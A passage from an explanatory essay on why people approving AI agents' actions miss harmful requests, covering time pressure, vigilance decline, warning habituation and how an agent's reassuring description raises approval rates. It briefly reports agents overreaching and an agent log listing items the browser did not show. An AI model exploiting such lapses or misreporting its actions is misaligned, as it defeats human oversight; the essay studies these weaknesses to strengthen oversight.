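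Hurrying can also lose more time than it saves. Suppose one unit of time in the model is 10 seconds. The unhurried approver then spends about 6 seconds on a harmless request and the hurried one about 1.5, a saving of nearly 5 seconds. But the hurried approver wrongly denies almost 4 more of every hundred harmless requests. If each false alarm wastes five minutes, as in the earlier example, this adds 11 seconds per prompt, not counting the extra misses. An approver who cared only about finishing sooner would do better to approve everything unread, which may be why work pressure is so dangerous.

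### Less sensitive, more lenient, or both?

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to decide whether an X-ray image of a bag contained a gun or knife. Half of the images did. Participants glimpsed the whole image, then explored it through a small window they moved with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of it they inspected.

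People with 5 seconds rather than 10 got 9.4 percentage points fewer of the threat images right and 4.0 points fewer of the harmless ones. Their sensitivity was 1.96, compared with 2.81 for the 10-second group. The study measured sensitivity with d_a, a measure related to d′ that allows the two bell curves to have different widths. The 5-second group's criterion was 0.20 higher, which for an approver would be a shift towards approving.

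*Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2017) reports an experiment with looser deadlines and rarer mismatches, the equivalent of harmful requests. Students compared 200 pairs of photographs and decided whether each pair showed the same person, as a passport officer does when looking for impostors. Only 15 or 16 of the pairs were mismatches. Each block of trials had a target for the average time per pair, and a speed gauge and a picture of a queue showed participants whether they were keeping up. They could spend longer on a difficult pair if they made up the time later, so the task was more like hurrying to finish a piece of work than facing a deadline on each approval prompt.

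An earlier experiment by Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016), *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, used the same kind of display, with equal numbers of matches and mismatches. The results of the three face-matching experiments, with a lean towards "match" translated into a lean towards approving, were as follows:

| Experiment | Target time per pair | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers (Bindemann and colleagues) | 10 to 2 seconds | Lower at the shortest times | No overall effect of time |
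| Rare mismatches, 80 people (Fysh and Bindemann) | 10 to 2 seconds | Lower at 4 and 2 seconds than at 10 | No reliable effect of time |
| Rare mismatches, 60 people (Fysh and Bindemann) | 8 to 2 seconds | Lower at 4 seconds than at 6 | Closer to approving at 4 seconds than at 6 |

In the last of these experiments, participants recognised 54% of mismatches at 4 seconds, about 11 percentage points lower than at 8 seconds, while their accuracy on matching pairs hardly changed. Participants who fell behind in that experiment also heard prompts such as "go faster!", which added pressure. But each person saw only three or four mismatches at each speed, so these experiments could easily have missed a modest change in the criterion.

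Time pressure lowered sensitivity in all four experiments and shifted the criterion in two. Sturman, Valenzuela and colleagues (2023), in *The role of cue utilization in the detection of phishing emails*, report a similar effect on sensitivity from two email-sorting experiments with 191 people each. People distinguished phishing from genuine messages better when they had more time, whereas response bias depended on how many suspicious features an email had. Valenzuela (2021), in *Individual Differences in Phishing Susceptibility*, a student thesis, describes a similar task in which each email disappeared after 7 or 15 seconds and people then chose one of ten categories for it. This limits what people can read but not how long they can think about it.

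The drift-diffusion model can explain some of the disagreement about the criterion. When matches and mismatches are equally common, people have little reason to start out favouring either answer, so there is no initial bias for time pressure to magnify. Fysh and Bindemann's participants knew that mismatches were less common, which gave them a reason to favour "match", and time pressure shifted the criterion in one of their two experiments.

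The bag-screening result is harder to explain by closer boundaries alone. People with 10 seconds leaned slightly towards reporting a threat (a criterion of −0.24), while people with 5 seconds were almost neutral (−0.05). If time pressure had only brought the boundaries closer and left the lean unchanged, people with 5 seconds should have reported threats even more readily.

One possible reason is that the experiment counted a missing answer as "no threat". Like the rule that approves unanswered prompts, this raises the criterion without changing how people judge. Another is that someone who finds a knife can answer immediately, but someone who has found nothing when time runs out has to choose, and "no threat" is the natural choice. An approver who has read half of a long command and seen nothing wrong is in the same position.

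When a bag contained a threat, hurried participants also uncovered about as much of the image as the others, but they moved the window faster and missed the threat more often. The drift itself may have fallen because each glance yielded less information. The worked example keeps the drift at 1 and moves only the boundaries, so it may understate the effect of haste on someone skimming a command.

Hurried people also relied more on past experience of where threats tend to be. In the bag-screening experiment, 70% of the threats appeared in the same quarter of the image. With 10 seconds, people found threats equally well anywhere in the image, but with 5 seconds they were 4.8 points more accurate when the threat was in its usual place. Similarly, an approver in a hurry might check the first word of a command for "delete" and miss an unfamiliar web address at the end.

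### How much time is enough?

More time doesn't help if people don't use it. Fysh and Bindemann's participants had a target of 8 seconds per pair but took only about 3 seconds on average, even though they were getting many mismatches wrong. This was probably because they underestimated how hard it is to compare unfamiliar faces. Approvers could make the same mistake with commands that look familiar, and removing a countdown would do little to help someone who already answers long before it ends.

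Some tasks benefit from much longer time limits. In *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* (2024), people estimated probabilities from information about causes and effects, with a deadline of 6, 9 or 20 seconds. They made smaller errors with 20 seconds than with 6 or 9. Working out what a command will do partly involves this kind of reasoning, so people may need more time to judge approval prompts than photographs of faces. If the approver has to open another file to see what `npm test` runs, even 20 seconds may be too short.

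Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action. That could be plenty of time to notice that nobody asked for travel insurance, but far too little to follow a shell script. A single recommended reading time for all approval prompts would therefore make little sense.

### Do hurried people rely more on the machine?

An agent that proposes an action is in effect advising the person to approve it. If haste makes people follow advice more often, it could increase approvals even without any of the changes described so far. Experiments with automated aids have produced conflicting results about how much more often people follow advice when rushed.

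Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, asked people to find targets in a simulated drone mission with an automated aid. People under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable. Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, describe a related result by Rice and Keller. People with enough time tended to ignore a very reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid and did as well as it would have alone, or better. Tunstall and Rice found that time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to see.

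Studies of bag screening have not found this benefit. In two experiments in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020), people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each image. When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, the shorter limit harmed performance with or without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit harmed only the people who had no aid, and it did not help the others. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

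In the 2021 bag-screening experiment, people also had an aid for half of the images, and there was no sign that hurried people depended on it more. The aid was right 85% of the time. Rieger and colleagues suggest that relying on it too much would have been unwise, since people working alone were more accurate than people using it. This reasoning is less convincing for the hurried group, whose overall accuracy was 83.7%. They would have done slightly better by copying the aid every time. Rieger and colleagues also point out that earlier studies set much tighter deadlines, which may have left people little choice but to follow the advice.

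People may check less when they have a better aid. Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* reports a simulated medical search in which time pressure reduced sensitivity when people worked alone, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. People searched less of the image under time pressure, and also when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey conclude that people were following the aid's advice without thoroughly checking it. The aid alone still had higher sensitivity than the people who used it.

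A rise in how often people follow advice can be misleading, because haste also makes their own first answers worse. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could then change their answer. Neither answer had a time limit.

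| | Faces shown for 2 seconds | Faces shown for 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the advice | 62.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy after the advice | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| Answers changed | 17.7% | 14.8% |

Hua and colleagues interpret the extra changes as greater reliance on the system, but they note that people who make more mistakes have more opportunities to change their minds. Those extra opportunities may explain most of the difference. By a rough calculation from these figures, participants switched in about half of the cases where they disagreed with the system, whether they had seen the faces for 2 seconds or 10.

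The most important question for an approver is whether people accept the system's mistakes. In this experiment, wrong advice from the system lowered accuracy by 44% of the initial level after 2 seconds of viewing, 45% after 5 and 31% after 10. These differences were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment was a weak test of whether less viewing time makes people accept more errors.

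*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested this with an AI that made many more errors. Participants used logical rules to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best medicine 20% of the time and a wrong medicine 20% of the time. People under time pressure saw a countdown for the whole session and another for each puzzle. The puzzle countdown turned red after 60 seconds, but they could keep working. The researchers measured how often people gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best.

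In an experiment with 316 people, each of whom worked either with or without the timers throughout, this rate depended on when the advice appeared:

| When the AI gave its advice | Followed poor advice, no timers | Followed poor advice, with timers |
|---|---|---|
| Together with the puzzle | 41% | 59% |
| After the person's first answer | 36% | 44% |

When people saw the advice together with the puzzle, they rejected poor advice 59% of the time without a timer but only 41% of the time with one. Their average time per puzzle fell from 76 to 41 seconds. Seeing the two together is the condition closest to an approval prompt, where the agent has already chosen an action before the person starts to think about it. Poor advice then corresponds to a harmful request, though choosing a second-best medicine is a much milder mistake than approving a harmful command. Swaroop and colleagues don't report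 how often people rejected the best advice, so we can't tell whether haste made people less able to distinguish good advice from bad or just more willing to accept any advice.

In their other experiment, with 159 people, participants did not follow poor advice significantly more with timers (56%) than without them (51%). Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. People who had worked under pressure stayed quick when the timers disappeared, which made the blocks more alike. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people learned a faster way of working and kept it, even at some loss of accuracy. If approvers do the same, one rushed afternoon could affect how they read prompts on quieter days.

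People may also delegate more when the pressure comes from the task as a whole. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people match missiles to missions in a simulated planning task that became more urgent towards the end. Participants used the automation more often under pressure, but their approach did not change significantly. Similarly, a coding agent's user might click "Yes, and don't ask again" an hour before a release. They would then see fewer prompts, though they might read those as carefully as before.

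It is also unclear when in a decision advice takes effect. *Automated decision aids* (2023) used a computational model to study whether people treat an aid as an adviser or let its verdict trigger their answer more directly. In an air traffic control task, people did better with the aid than without it when it was right, and worse when it was wrong. In the drift-diffusion model, an agent's proposal could shift the starting point towards "approve" or keep pulling the marker that way as the person reads. Haste would magnify the effect of a fixed head start, as in the worked example, but would give a steady pull less time to act.

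An agent that asks for permission also differs from the aids in most of these experiments because it always recommends approval. A screening aid sometimes warns of a threat, so a hurried person who follows it gains some of its ability to detect threats. Following the agent more often can only reduce hits and false alarms together, so the gains that Rice and colleagues found with reliable aids are unlikely to carry over to a person who is there to catch the agent's mistakes.

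None of these deadline experiments used approval prompts. Wauters's game did, but without an overall false-alarm rate, we can't tell whether time pressure made players worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or more willing to approve requests in general. A researcher could test this by giving approvers the same mix of harmful and harmless requests under several time limits, and recording unanswered prompts separately from approvals and denials.

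## What changes over a long run of prompts?

An approver with no deadline may still deny fewer harmful requests as a session goes on. Testers in Anthropic's coding study denied about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier behind auto mode blocked the same share of early and late commands, so the later ones were probably no harder to recognise.

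Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who saw it after answering 50 prompts may have been working faster, or reading less carefully from the start, than those who saw it early. Anthropic does not say how it decided when the command would appear in a session, or how many testers saw it late. Since 13.6% of all testers denied the command, the late group had at most about 300 people, unless testers did better in the middle of a session than at the start. Even so, a drop of 12 percentage points is too large to be due to chance unless the late group was tiny.

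### Three ways to get from 17% to 5%

The drop does not show whether testers became worse at recognising danger or more willing to approve, because Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for any part of the session. Suppose that early on, testers denied 3% of harmless commands, which is the share of all prompts that ordinary users deny. The late figure then fits very different accounts:

| | H | F | d′ | c |
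|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Late, if false alarms stay at 3% | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| Late, if false alarms fall to 0.5% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |
| Late, if testers approve 71% of prompts unread | 5% | 0.9% | 0.73 | 2.01 |

If false alarms stayed at 3%, testers lost most of their ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If false alarms fell to 0.5%, testers could tell them apart as well as before but needed more evidence before denying a command. In the last row, testers read fewer than a third of the commands but judge those exactly as they did at the start.

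When the harmful curve moves left and the false-alarm rate stays the same, the criterion c rises even though the cut-off has not moved relative to the harmless curve. c measures the cut-off's distance from the midpoint between the two curves, and that midpoint moves left with the harmful curve. A rise in c alone is therefore poor evidence that people have become more lenient.

Anthropic or another company could narrow this down by counting how often users deny harmless commands early and late in sessions. Under the three accounts, users would deny about 30, 5 and 9 of every 1,000 harmless prompts late in a session. Harmless prompts are plentiful, so this would quickly show whether the false-alarm rate had stayed at 3%. It would take more data, or a different kind of test, to distinguish a higher cut-off from unread prompts.

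### Watching a clock for two hours

Psychologists have studied how people perform on long monitoring tasks since the Second World War, when Norman Mackworth investigated why radar and sonar operators missed more signals towards the end of a shift. In experiments he published in 1948, people watched a single hand move around a blank clock face in small, equal steps and had to report when it occasionally made a larger jump. Detections fell by 10 to 15 percent in the first half hour, then declined more slowly over the remaining hour and a half. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement.

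Gyles, Yamani and McCarley write in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that hundreds of laboratory studies have since reproduced the effect. They explain that people's cut-offs often rise during a watch, presumably because people adapt to how rare the signals are. Sensitivity falls under narrower conditions. In 1979, Parasuraman found losses mainly when events came quickly and the task relied on memory, for example when people had to compare each event with a remembered standard. Gyles and colleagues cite a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues as further support for the view that sensitivity falls when events are fast and the task is demanding.

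Approval prompts meet only one of these conditions. They load memory, because approvers have to remember what they asked the agent to do and what it has done so far, but they arrive slowly. Vigilance researchers often use 40 events a minute to produce a loss of sensitivity, whereas Yan's participants handled seven or eight actions a minute, and a coding agent may go several minutes without asking anything. If Parasuraman's result carries over, a higher cut-off is more likely than a loss of sensitivity to explain the decline Anthropic reported.

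An approver's job also differs from Mackworth's clock test in that the approver is alerted to each decision and can usually take their time to answer. Someone watching the clock can miss a jump if their mind wanders for a second, whereas the same lapse in an approver only delays the agent, unless they click Yes without reading.

### Do people really lose sensitivity?

In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that the usual measures of sensitivity are inappropriate for modern vigilance tasks and give largely uninterpretable results. They also presented data from a new task, in which people judged the meaning of words, as evidence that detection can decline without a loss of sensitivity.

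Approvers deny so few harmless requests that a small test could easily make a higher cut-off for denial look like lower sensitivity. Suppose an approver denies 60% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones, then raises the cut-off by half a standard deviation. The true rates fall to 40% and 0.1%, while d′, the measure of sensitivity, stays at 2.83. But in a test with 50 harmless requests, the approver will probably deny none of them either before or after the change. After the standard correction for zero counts, the estimated false-alarm rate is about 1% both times, so measured d′ falls from 2.6 to 2.1.

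In *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* (2017), Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues replied that Thomson, Besner and Smilek had misinterpreted earlier research and misapplied it to their own study. Two of these critics, Hancock and Szalma, later co-wrote *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019), in which 130 people did the word task in a laboratory. The results matched the original results when the researchers used corrected or nonparametric measures of detection. This supports the original data more than the broader argument, since people could still lose sensitivity on other tasks.

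### Separating lapses from leniency

In a lapse of attention, a person answers without taking in what is in front of them. Lapses make sensitivity (d′) harder to measure because a test with yes-or-no answers yields only two numbers, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. These aren't enough to determine the four unknowns in a model that allows for lapses: sensitivity, the cut-off, how often people lapse, and how often they answer "yes" when they do.

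McCarley and Yamani avoided this problem in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021) by using signals of varying strength. In such a task, people might see pairs of dots and report when the gap between them is larger than some standard. Plotting the share of "yes" answers against the size of the gap gives an S-shaped curve. If people raise their cut-off, the curve shifts towards larger gaps. If they lose sensitivity, it becomes less steep. Lapses of attention change the ends of the curve, because someone who isn't looking will sometimes miss even a very large gap.

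With 99 young adults, McCarley and Yamani found evidence of all three changes between the first and last parts of the watch. People raised their cut-offs, lost some sensitivity and lapsed more often. Later studies have confirmed the first and last of these but cast doubt on the loss of sensitivity:

- Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, repeated the experiment online and compared the first and last four minutes. They found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a higher cut-off, but very weak evidence of lower sensitivity.
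- *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, a commentary on the 2021 paper, reanalysed data from 553 people on a different task. As its title indicates, it treats cut-offs and lapses as the general causes of the decline.
- Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, reached the same conclusion in a replication whose plan they had registered in advance.
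- *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* tested 356 people with blurred, noisy images at 40 a minute, conditions meant to encourage a loss of sensitivity. It reports decisive evidence against one, and attributes an earlier study's apparent loss to a mistake in the statistical model.

The same method could distinguish the last two rows of the table on Anthropic's study. Suppose testers deny an obviously destructive command 95% of the time at the start of a session. If they then raise their cut-off by 0.69 standard deviations, as in the row with 0.5% false alarms, they will still deny it about 83% of the time. If they instead approve 71% of prompts without reading them, they will miss the danger in those prompts however obvious it is, and will deny the command only 28% of the time.

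### A watch that involves reading

Most vigilance experiments use simple shapes, lines or sounds, and the results are much less consistent when people have to interpret symbols. Gyles and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment by Warm and colleagues with pairs of digits. Detection fell over time when people had to spot pairs whose digits differed by no more than one, but rose when a second rule about the digits' sum made the task harder. Other researchers could not reproduce the rise.

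Gyles and colleagues' own experiment is a closer match to approval prompts. They told 200 people to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit numbers appeared, representing activity on four servers. The numbers averaged just below 500 for normal activity and just above 500 for malicious activity, with a lot of overlap. Activity was malicious on a fifth of trials, and participants pressed a key when they judged that it was.

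Performance hardly changed over the 12-minute watch. Between the first and last four minutes, hits fell by 1.0 percentage point and false alarms by 0.8, and neither change was clearly different from zero. In the model behind these figures, several small changes appear to have partly cancelled out. Participants lapsed on 7% of trials at the end, up from 5%, and during a lapse they became less likely to guess "malicious". But they also got better at estimating the average of the four numbers, and their cut-off stayed the same.

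This is mildly reassuring about short sessions of reading and judging. However, Gyles and colleagues excluded 20 people whose d′ was below 0.25 in any third of the watch, which would have removed anyone who gave up near the end. Twelve minutes is also short compared with an afternoon of coding, and the participants had nothing else to do, whereas each prompt interrupts an approver's work on a project.

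### Getting used to the box

A person can also notice a message less and less because they have seen it so often. This is called habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes it as an involuntary form of learning that does not depend on reward or penalty. The paper distinguishes it from habit, in which people learn to act automatically because the action has led to good results. An approver may develop both, looking less closely at the prompt because it is familiar and clicking Yes automatically because doing so has always let the work continue.

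The best-known field data come from web browsers. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt published records of 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Some warned of sites with malicious software, some of phishing sites, and some of problems with a site's certificate, the file that proves its identity to the browser. Clicking through a warning is much like approving a request:

| Type of warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
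|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most of these warnings, unlike in Claude Code, where the approval rate is 97%. But among Chrome's certificate warnings, people were most likely to ignore the kind they saw most often. Certificates from an unrecognised issuer caused 56% of the warnings, and people clicked through 82% of those. Expired certificates caused 18%, and people clicked through 57% of those. People were also faster with the more common kind, clicking through about half of those warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates.

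Akhawe and Felt took this as a sign of warning fatigue. It may be, but they compared different kinds of warning rather than following the same people over time, and the kinds may differ in how often they indicate real danger. Firefox could also save a user's decision about a site, but Chrome couldn't. Someone who turned back from one faulty site and visited another nine times would therefore have clicked through 90% of warnings in Chrome and 50% in Firefox, without being any more careless in Chrome. Since nobody knows which warnings were correct, we can't calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate from the data.

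### Following the same people for weeks

Vance and colleagues measured habituation more directly by scanning 15 people's brains and tracking their eyes on five consecutive days. Participants saw 260 images a day for three seconds each, including 40 security warnings that each appeared four times, and rated how severe each one was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed between showings, with a red background, a warning symbol or an animation.

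People's eyes came to rest on an image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Vance and colleagues included new images each day to separate the effect of repetition from general tiredness. Responses in visual areas of the brain also weakened as warnings repeated within a session. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues report a sharp drop after only the second exposure.

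By a rough calculation from the eye-tracking results, a night without warnings restored about half of the attention people had lost during a day's session, and this recovery shrank as the week went on. Attention declined more slowly for warnings whose appearance changed.

People might look at a warning less but still respond correctly because they already know what it says, so the second experiment measured their responses. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students visited an app store on their own phones, then installed and ranked three apps. Before each installation, a message listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data, and students had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started. Rejecting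 such an app counts as a hit.

| Design of the message | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changing appearance | 87% | 76% |

The students saw fewer than five of these messages a day, which is too few to tire anybody, so the vigilance decrement can't explain the decline. People in the group with the fixed design grew used to the message even though the part that mattered, the list of permissions, differed from one app to the next. An approval prompt similarly shows a new command in a familiar box.

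An experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, which Vance and colleagues cite, was more similar to Anthropic's planted command. People saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and when its contents then changed, only 14% noticed immediately.

The app-store results have the same gap as Anthropic's. Vance and colleagues analysed only the risky requests, so we don't know whether students also rejected fewer safe apps. If the students' sensitivity stayed the same, their cut-off rose by about 1.0 standard deviation with the fixed design and 0.4 with the changing one. If they instead installed more and more apps without reading the list, both hits and false alarms would have fallen, and their sensitivity would have appeared to drop somewhat.

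Part of the decline may instead have occurred because students learned that they could safely ignore the warnings, since nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this "crying wolf" effect, but note that the apps were equally harmless in both groups. The 21-point gap at the end is therefore good evidence that appearance matters. Since both groups began at 87%, the changing messages can't simply have been more striking at the start. But learning could still explain the 11-point decline in the group with changing messages, and a similar part of the decline in the other group.

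### Tiredness, habituation or learning?

An approver who has answered hundreds of harmless prompts has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. Unlike habituation, this expectation is inferred from evidence and can be correct. The formula for the best criterion gives a rough idea of how much it could explain. A newcomer might start with expectations equivalent to having seen 100 prompts, one of them harmful. After 50 harmless prompts, their estimate of the base rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 150, which raises ln β* by 0.41. With a d′ of 0.93, their best criterion rises by 0.44, nearly two thirds of the 0.69 in the row with 0.5% false alarms. A developer whose expectations rest on 1,000 prompts, again with one harmful, should raise the criterion by only 0.05 after the same 50 prompts.

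This kind of learning could therefore explain much of a newcomer's decline within one session, but hardly any of an experienced user's. It could also lead people to stop reading prompts, since one that is almost certainly harmless may not be worth the time. People may therefore leave a prompt unread without being habituated or fatigued.

These explanations make different predictions about what would restore an approver's caution:

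| What happens | Tiredness or wandering attention | Habituation | Learning that prompts are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rest | Performance recovers | Attention partly recovers | No change |
| A new look for the same prompt | Little change | Attention recovers, then fades again | No change |
| A real incident | A brief recovery at most | Attention recovers, then fades again | A lasting rise in denials |

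Vance and colleagues' results fit habituation in the first two rows. In the app store, students were more likely to reject a risky app after a break of at least a day. In the statistical model, the benefit of a break was about the same size as the harm from 29 extra warnings, though with a wide margin of error. Someone who had only learned that the warnings were empty would have had no reason to become more careful after a break.

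Nobody in these experiments suffered a real incident. In the formula, one harmful request would roughly double the estimated base rate for both the newcomer and the experienced developer, and lower the best criterion by about 0.75 at a d′ of 0.93. That would more than undo the effect of 50 harmless prompts on the newcomer. But the approver has to find out that the request was harmful. Hearing about other people's incidents may not be enough, since the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of one were no more careful than the rest.

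## How does the agent's own description of an action change the decision?

An approval prompt usually shows the action and the agent's account of it, meaning the agent's description of or justification for the action. In the prompt from Claude Code, the action was `npm test` and the account was "Run the test suite". Plain English is quicker to read than a command, so a busy approver may base the decision mostly on the account.

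### Informing, replacing inspection and reassuring

An accurate description can include facts the approver would not otherwise know, such as which files a command will change. Harmful requests then look worse and harmless ones look better, so d′ rises and the approver has more hits and fewer false alarms.

A reviewer may also read the agent's description instead of inspecting the action, for example by reading "Run the test suite" and skipping the command. If harmful and harmless requests have equally ordinary descriptions, this reviewer can't tell them apart, and d′ falls.

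Confident or friendly wording can also make any action feel safer to approve. The approver then needs more evidence before denying it, so c rises, and hits and false alarms both fall.

The table applies each effect to the balanced approver from earlier. The sizes are invented.

| Effect of the account | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Adds true information | 89% | 11% | 2.50 | 0 |
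| Replaces inspection on half of the prompts, all of which the approver approves | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Makes every action feel safer | 40% | 2.6% | 1.68 | 1.09 |

The last two rows have the same hit rate and differ only in the false-alarm rate, which falls much further when the cut-off rises than when the approver skips commands. Telling the two cases apart matters in practice because an approver who skips commands needs a reason to look at them, while one with a high cut-off already looks at them.

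True information can also reduce only one kind of error. If an agent explains why an alarming but harmless command is necessary, false alarms fall while hits stay the same, which raises both d′ and c. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) found a similar pattern when people judged a question-answering system. Compared with seeing only the system's confidence, every kind of explanation helped people accept correct answers, but only some kinds helped them reject wrong ones.

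### When people judge the description

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, compared prompts that showed different amounts of information. Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. One group of 20 saw a short description of each action, and another also saw the exact arguments, meaning details such as the recipient and the attached file. Their counts give these values:

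| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests denied (H) | Legitimate requests denied (F) | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 54 of 120 (45.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact arguments | 68 of 120 (56.7%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 seconds |

People who saw the arguments caught more unsafe requests and took about seven seconds longer. They seemed slightly more sensitive and slightly less lenient, but with 20 people in each group, both differences could easily be chance. The gain from arguments was bound to be limited, since two thirds of the unsafe requests broke the user's restriction only because of earlier steps, as when an agent sends a permitted recipient a file built from forbidden data. The experiment's other two interfaces also showed those earlier steps, and they are discussed with the remedies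 in "Which changes make approval catch more harm?".

Hossain and colleagues varied how much people saw, but not how the agent worded its description. Their results therefore suggest what people lose when they have only a description. They don't show whether a description distracts people from better evidence on the same screen.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that an agent's description of its actions can change a person's decision. The paper covers three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser and lists its steps as it works. In the first study, one participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed the log, although the browser showed only two.

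In the second study, people judged whether an agent's answer to a question was correct, using one of three summaries of its work. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and the most with a summary organised around the requirements of the task. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A sensible plan is some evidence of a good result, but people can't tell from the plan whether the agent made a mistake in carrying it out.

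For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right, which could make them less likely to look again. Each study had only 12 participants, so the results are better evidence of how an account can mislead people than of how often it does. The participants also checked answers rather than approving actions in advance.

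### The wording of a permission request

The closest evidence on how wording affects people's decisions comes from phone apps. In *The Power of Words*, Elbitar, Hart and Bugiel (2025) studied "rationales", the messages that explain why an app wants a permission such as camera access. Of the 720 sentences they examined from popular Android apps, 58% named a specific feature that needed the permission, 30% named none, and 2% promised that the app would use the permission only for a stated purpose or would not misuse it. They then tested different phrasings on 960 people online.

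Phrasing alone changed people's decisions. In one comparison, a vague message asked for camera access so that the app would work correctly, while a more specific one explained that the app could not scan documents without the camera and promised that no personal data would leave the phone. People were more likely to grant permission after the specific message. They also felt better informed, more satisfied and more in control. According to a news article from CISPA, the German research centre where the researchers work, Elbitar thinks people approve more often because they feel informed and in control.

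People can feel informed without being able to tell good requests from bad ones. The reference to scanning documents is useful if it is true, because a person can compare it with what they were trying to do. The promise about personal data is harder to use, since most people can't check it and a dishonest developer could make the same promise. If harmful and harmless apps both used the second message, people would approve more of each, as they would with a higher criterion. Elbitar and colleagues measured how often people granted permission and how they felt about it, but not how well they separated harmful apps from harmless ones, so the results can't show how much of the effect came from information and how much from reassurance.

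In other experiments, giving a reason made no difference to permission decisions, so the effect of a reason probably depends on the request. People can also miss overreach when the wording isn't persuasive. Yan's prompts described the actions neutrally, and people who decided on every action still approved 40% of the overreaching ones.

An experiment on approval prompts could separate the three effects by keeping the commands the same and changing only the agent's account of them. Some people would see each command, harmful or harmless, with a plain account, and others would see it with a reassuring one. If the reassuring account lowered the hit rate but left d′ unchanged, people would still be weighing the command, but with a higher cut-off. A fall in d′ would suggest that they had stopped looking at the command.

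### Longer, surer and less sure

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied the length and confidence of explanations separately. Participants saw a question and a language model's answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. In the main experiments on wording, 179 people each judged 40 answers. Each explanation began with some version of "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long justification, a short one or none.

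People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence. Under the two-curve model, these areas correspond to a d′ of about 0.14 and 0.25. This gap is small, and the statistical analysis found moderate evidence of no difference.

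An agent that added a paragraph of justification to every prompt might have a similar effect, making its requests seem safer without helping people judge them. This assumes that people who are more confident in an answer would also be more willing to approve an action, which Steyvers and colleagues did not test. The multiple-choice questions were also hard for people without specialist knowledge, so the experiment is more relevant to someone approving a shell command they can't read than to an expert who can spot a bad argument.

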